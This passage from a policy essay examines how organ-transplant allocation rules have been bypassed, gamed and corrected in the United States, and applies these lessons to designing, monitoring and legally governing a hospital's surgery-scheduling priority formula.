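For years, an OPTN oversight committee reviewed cases of out-of-sequence allocation and closed more than 99.5% of them without action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Organ groups, hospitals skirt transplant waiting lists*. In February 2025, HRSA ordered closer oversight, including an audit of cases that staff had coded as "other, specify" and a ban on offering organs in batches (OPTN, 2025). OPTN also had to propose a definition of out-of-sequence allocation, which it did that June, according to a letter from HRSA (2025). By then, about a fifth of transplants from deceased donors bypassed someone higher on the waiting list.

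FedScoop's *HHS launches public dashboard for organ donations occurring out of order* describes the dashboard HRSA launched in August 2025. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) adds that the agency now compiles a compliance report on every procurement organisation. It also explains that work on the composite score for kidneys stopped because HRSA wanted the out-of-order donations dealt with first.

A lasting solution needs an official fast route with a clear trigger, but finding a workable trigger has proved difficult. A draft that OPTN's kidney committee discussed in May 2025 would have classed a kidney as "hard to place" after six hours in cold storage. In August, the committee considered an objection from OPTN's data advisers, who said that current records can't show how long a kidney had been in storage when it was first offered out of sequence. Nobody could therefore check whether the kidney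 had reached the six-hour threshold by then, and the policy "would not be auditable", according to OPTN's minutes.

In April 2026, the board heard about a standard definition of an offer, with compulsory electronic records, and about criteria for the fast route. OPTN's (2026) summary reports that bypassing had decreased since 2025 but that several parts of the work were paused or unfinished. The share of organs allocated out of sequence fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026, according to later newspaper reporting cited in a paper on heart transplants. The new rules weren't yet in force, so scrutiny alone seems to have changed behaviour considerably.

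The dispute now extends to lung allocation. HRSA's *June 2026 update* (2026) says that more lungs were allocated out of sequence after the composite score was introduced in 2023, and invites comments on changes to the score. In a letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation, patient groups argue that the problem had "largely resolved itself".

HRSA's *July 2026 update* (2026) announces work on a regulation that would, for the first time, let the health secretary directly enforce specific OPTN policies. A separate January proposal on procurement organisations also raises out-of-sequence allocation, according to Hall Render's *Proposed OPO Rule Signals Broad Operational and Compliance Changes Across the Donation* (2026). Mondaq's *The OPO Rule And Your Hospital's Business Model* forecasts a final version in late 2026. The government's kidney plan of 20 October promises to hold hospitals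 more accountable too, but Mintz's *HHS's Kidney Care Plan Puts Hospitals In The Spotlight* (2026) notes that it is a roadmap and not a rule. No official fast route for kidneys appears to have taken effect by the end of October 2026.

### Treatment that changes to fit the rule

Staff can also follow a list exactly and still defeat its purpose by changing the facts it uses. Since 2018, the American rules for donor hearts have sorted adults into six tiers of urgency instead of three. A patient's tier depends partly on the device supporting the heart. A balloon pump, threaded into the main artery for temporary support, puts a patient in the second tier. A durable pump, implanted for the long term, puts a patient in the fourth, a lower priority than under the old rules.

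Afterward, the share of patients whom doctors supported with a balloon pump until transplant rose from 7.0% to 24.9%, according to a study by Huckaby and colleagues cited in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026).

This could happen without anyone lying, since the patients really did have the pumps. Choosing the durable pump would have lowered a patient's place in the queue, so under the new rule a balloon pump could be the better choice for that patient, despite risks such as bleeding and poor blood flow to the abdominal organs. But if many doctors reason this way, having the pump no longer shows who is sickest, and patients run extra risks just to avoid falling behind each other in the queue. Some of the increase may also have had ordinary medical reasons. Doctors have since moved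 towards a newer type of temporary pump, but Anagnostides and colleagues say the incentive is the same.

They argue that anyone who uses machine learning to design an allocation policy has to model how doctors will react to it. Suppose a model learns from old records that patients with balloon pumps tend to die soon, and the new policy gives them priority. Doctors then fit pumps in patients who are less ill, and the old prediction becomes wrong because the policy relied on it. Retraining the model on new records lowers the priority a pump gives a patient, doctors react again, and the cycle settles only under certain conditions. The simulations behind the lung weights, which replayed past patients, are open to a similar objection.

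A composite score removes the jump between tiers but leaves the incentive to exaggerate urgency. In the theatre formula, adding ten points to a patient's urgency raises their priority as much as nine weeks of waiting. The order would hardly change if every surgeon exaggerated by ten points, but if only half did, the honest surgeons' patients would move down the list.

Anagnostides and colleagues recommend relying on facts that are hard to manipulate and checking a random sample of cases, with a penalty when a board finds no medical justification. Exaggeration is no longer worthwhile once the chance of a check, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain, so a hospital that checks one referral in 20 needs a penalty more than 20 times the gain. The penalty should apply to the surgeon, perhaps by requiring a countersignature on every urgency score for six months, because moving the patient down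 would punish someone who did nothing wrong. Their position paper doesn't test any of this in a hospital, but after the jump in balloon pumps, it is hard to defend a policy that assumes doctors won't react to it.

### Exceptions to a score

No formula covers every patient, so designers must decide whether clinicians can ask for an exception. The United States ranks most liver candidates by MELD, a score based mainly on blood tests. If a hospital thinks the score understates a patient's urgency, it can request a higher one. UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) explains that the system automatically approves requests for nine diagnoses if the patient meets set criteria. Other requests go to the National Liver Review Board, whose members come from a nationwide pool of liver specialists.

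The most common reason for a request is liver cancer, which can threaten a patient's life while the blood tests still look good. Researchers examined 4,179 cancer requests from July 2022 to July 2024 that had not met the criteria for automatic approval. The board approved 84% and denied 15%, and hospitals withdrew the rest after approval. The patients it turned down had more aggressive cancer, with almost three times as much of a protein that tumours release into the blood. Scott Biggins, a co-author who chairs OPTN's liver committee, takes this as evidence that the automation hasn't gone too far and that people still judge the complicated cases properly.

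The 84% approval rate may also mean that the automatic criteria are narrower than the specialists think they should be, and the committee could probably write some of those approvals into policy. It already revises the board's guidance in this way. For example, OPTN's *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* proposes a standard score for patients with extensive damage to the bile ducts.

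When a liver score undervalued a patient with cancer, an American hospital could ask for more priority straight away. The British score seems to have offered clinicians no comparable way to do this, and patients had to wait almost three years for corrected equations. The 2025 review's draft recommendations included a route of appeal.

Without exceptions, every patient gets the same calculation, and nobody gains from having a persuasive doctor. An exception board helps only patients whose hospitals apply, and its default rules need monitoring. The American board approves a request automatically if reviewers don't respond within 21 days. For the theatre, a small board with a deadline of a day or two still seems better than no exceptions, provided that it publishes its reasons without naming patients and the committee reads them.

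Every exception also needs an end date. In April 2026, OPTN's president was still reminding transplant programmes to stop using pandemic-era flexibilities in donor screening, almost three years after the public health emergency ended.

### A wrong rule or a wrong override

An override is a human decision that departs from the software's output. One override says little, since a patient may simply have had a fever that morning. A few months of them can show where the specification is wrong, if the bookers record their reasons. Suppose they overrode the theatre software 60 times in its first six months:

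| What the overrides have in common | Number | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients of many surgeons who got worse after their last assessment | 24 | The rule uses urgency scores that are out of date | Reassess patients more often |
| Patients of one surgeon, with no shared medical reason | 15 | The overrides are wrong | The medical director reviews each one |
| Long operations moved off Friday afternoons | 12 | Staff are applying a priority that the committee never accepted | The committee accepts or rejects it |
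| Coded "other" | 9 | Unknown | Ask the bookers and add better codes |

When many surgeons override a rule for the same medical reason, the rule is usually missing something. Overrides that cluster around one person, department or time of day suggest that the cause is the people making them, though one surgeon may also be the first to notice a real problem with the rule.

A blind review gives better evidence of whether the rule or the override was wrong. An analyst removes the names from 20 overridden cases, hides which patient the software chose, and asks two surgeons from another hospital to choose. If both choose the bookers' patient, for a reason the committee accepts, the rule needs changing. If both choose the software's patient, the override was wrong. If they choose differently, the case was probably close, and neither the rule nor the override needs correcting. The analyst can also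 look for a natural comparison, as Yu and colleagues did with pairs of kidneys. If bookers say that no list can fill a late cancellation in time, the analyst can check whether other bookers filled similar gaps from the list.

All of this depends on decent records. By 2024, "other" was the largest category of refusal reasons that hospitals gave before the second kidney of a pair left the list, so it became harder to learn from the records why hospitals had refused, just as bypassing became common. An absence of overrides isn't reassuring, because staff may be following the software without thinking or entering false data to get the answer they want, as Colorado's benefits workers did.

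### Giving back lost waiting time

Correcting a formula doesn't correct the records already calculated with it. For decades, American laboratories estimated kidney function with equations that gave Black patients a result about 16% to 18% higher than anyone else with the same blood test, so their kidneys looked healthier than they were. This mattered for transplants because a patient who isn't yet on dialysis starts accruing waiting time only when estimated function falls to 20 or below.

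Suppose a patient's kidney function, by the equation without race, reached 20 in January 2019 and then fell by 3 points a year. The equation with race added 17%, so its estimate was 23.4 in January 2019 and didn't reach 20 until a year later, when the estimate without race was about 17. If the hospital had only switched equations in 2022, the patient's record would still have been missing the year from January 2019 to January 2020.

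In 2022, OPTN required hospitals to use the kidney-function equation that omits race. From January 2023, it also required them to review Black candidates' waiting times and restore any time lost because of the old equation. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that the policy led to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates, according to a study by Khazanchi and colleagues.

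The increase has since flattened out. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund says the policy has now given patients what they were owed, and he sees the plateau as the expected result of a successful one-off correction. He adds that transplants for other groups did not fall. When organs are scarce, moving one person up must delay someone else, so the delay was presumably too small or too widely spread to show up in the totals. The correction did nothing for people who never got onto the list, and Garimella considers getting onto it the larger remaining barrier.

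After any error in allocating theatre slots, the hospital needs to correct the system and then help the patients already affected. If a programmer's mistake subtracted pauses from waiting times for eight weeks, fixing the code protects only future patients. Someone then has to find the patients who should have reached day 330 during those weeks and offer them the next slots.

### A monitoring plan

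The surgical committee can attach a measure to each of its three priorities and add a few that show whether staff and data are still carrying them out:

| What the hospital wants | Measure | What triggers a review | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sickest first | A second surgeon regrades 50 waiting patients every quarter | More than five move up | Chair of the surgical committee |
| Nobody waits more than a year | Number of different patients past day 365 | More than five | Medical director |
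| Good use of theatre time | Share of staffed minutes spent operating | Below 80% for two months running | Theatre manager |
| Bookers follow the list | Overrides per 100 bookings, with reasons | More than 16 in a month | Head of booking |
| The software has current facts | Patients with no urgency score when the list is made | More than 2% | Head of patient records |
| No group loses out unnoticed | Treatment rates by specialty, age, district and length of operation | A fall of more than 10% from the forecast at launch | An analyst, who reports to the patient representative |

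These limits are examples, and a hospital should work out how often chance alone would breach the limits it sets. Suppose bookers normally override 10% of 100 bookings a month. A limit of 12 overrides would trigger a review in about one month in five with nothing wrong, and people would soon ignore the reviews. A limit of 16 would cause a false alarm in about one month in 50, but it would be slower to detect a small, real change.

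People also adapt to the measures. American heart transplant programmes report their results for a period that ends in April. Anagnostides and colleagues found that transplants and acceptance rates rise in May. The effect is small, but it would fit with hospitals putting off riskier operations until the new period. At the theatre, a manager could improve the figure in the second row of the table by taking patients off the list just before day 365. The count should therefore include anyone who leaves the list after day 330 without an operation, and the analyst should use a rolling period so that there is no deadline to aim for.

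Patients can spot errors that no measure covers, but only if they know what information the software holds about them. KSAT reported the story of Katherine Screws, who lost her small intestine in a car crash and expected a transplant in about six months. After a long wait, she learned at a meeting with a procurement organisation that hospitals differ in which organs they accept. She moved to another hospital and had her transplant within weeks, three years after the crash. She wished she had asked sooner, "What is the thing that's holding this up?" HRSA has since opened a telephone line for questions about the transplant system. The line had answered a little over 200 calls by January 2026, while about 100,000 people were waiting nationwide.

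The invented hospital could write to every patient who joins the list with their urgency score, the date the clock started and the expected length of the operation. A patient who disputes any of these would get an answer within ten working days from someone with the authority to correct it. A complaint about the rule itself would go to the committee, which would answer it at the next review. The hospital should also tell patients how many people went ahead of them by override and for what kinds of reasons, without identifying anyone.

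### Legal duties

The law also requires some of this monitoring, and the duties depend on where the hospital is and what kind of software it uses.

In the United States, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A federal rule issued in 2024 applies this ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. It gave hospitals until 1 May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule covers formulas and flowcharts as well as learned models, so it probably applies to a score that ranks patients by clinical urgency, but it leaves out ordinary appointment scheduling. The program that predicted spending showed that checking inputs isn't enough, so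 a hospital also needs to compare outcomes by group.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person, with stricter conditions when those decisions use health data. When it allows such decisions, patients can generally ask for human review and for meaningful information about the logic. These rules may still apply to a hospital even if a clerk approves every list. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

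The EU's AI Act adds duties such as record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring in use for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include those for emergency patient triage and those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as health care. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it probably wouldn't apply to the theatre formula, but it could apply to a learned model that supplied the urgency score. Because changing one input can bring new duties, the hospital's lawyer should see every change to the specification before it goes live.
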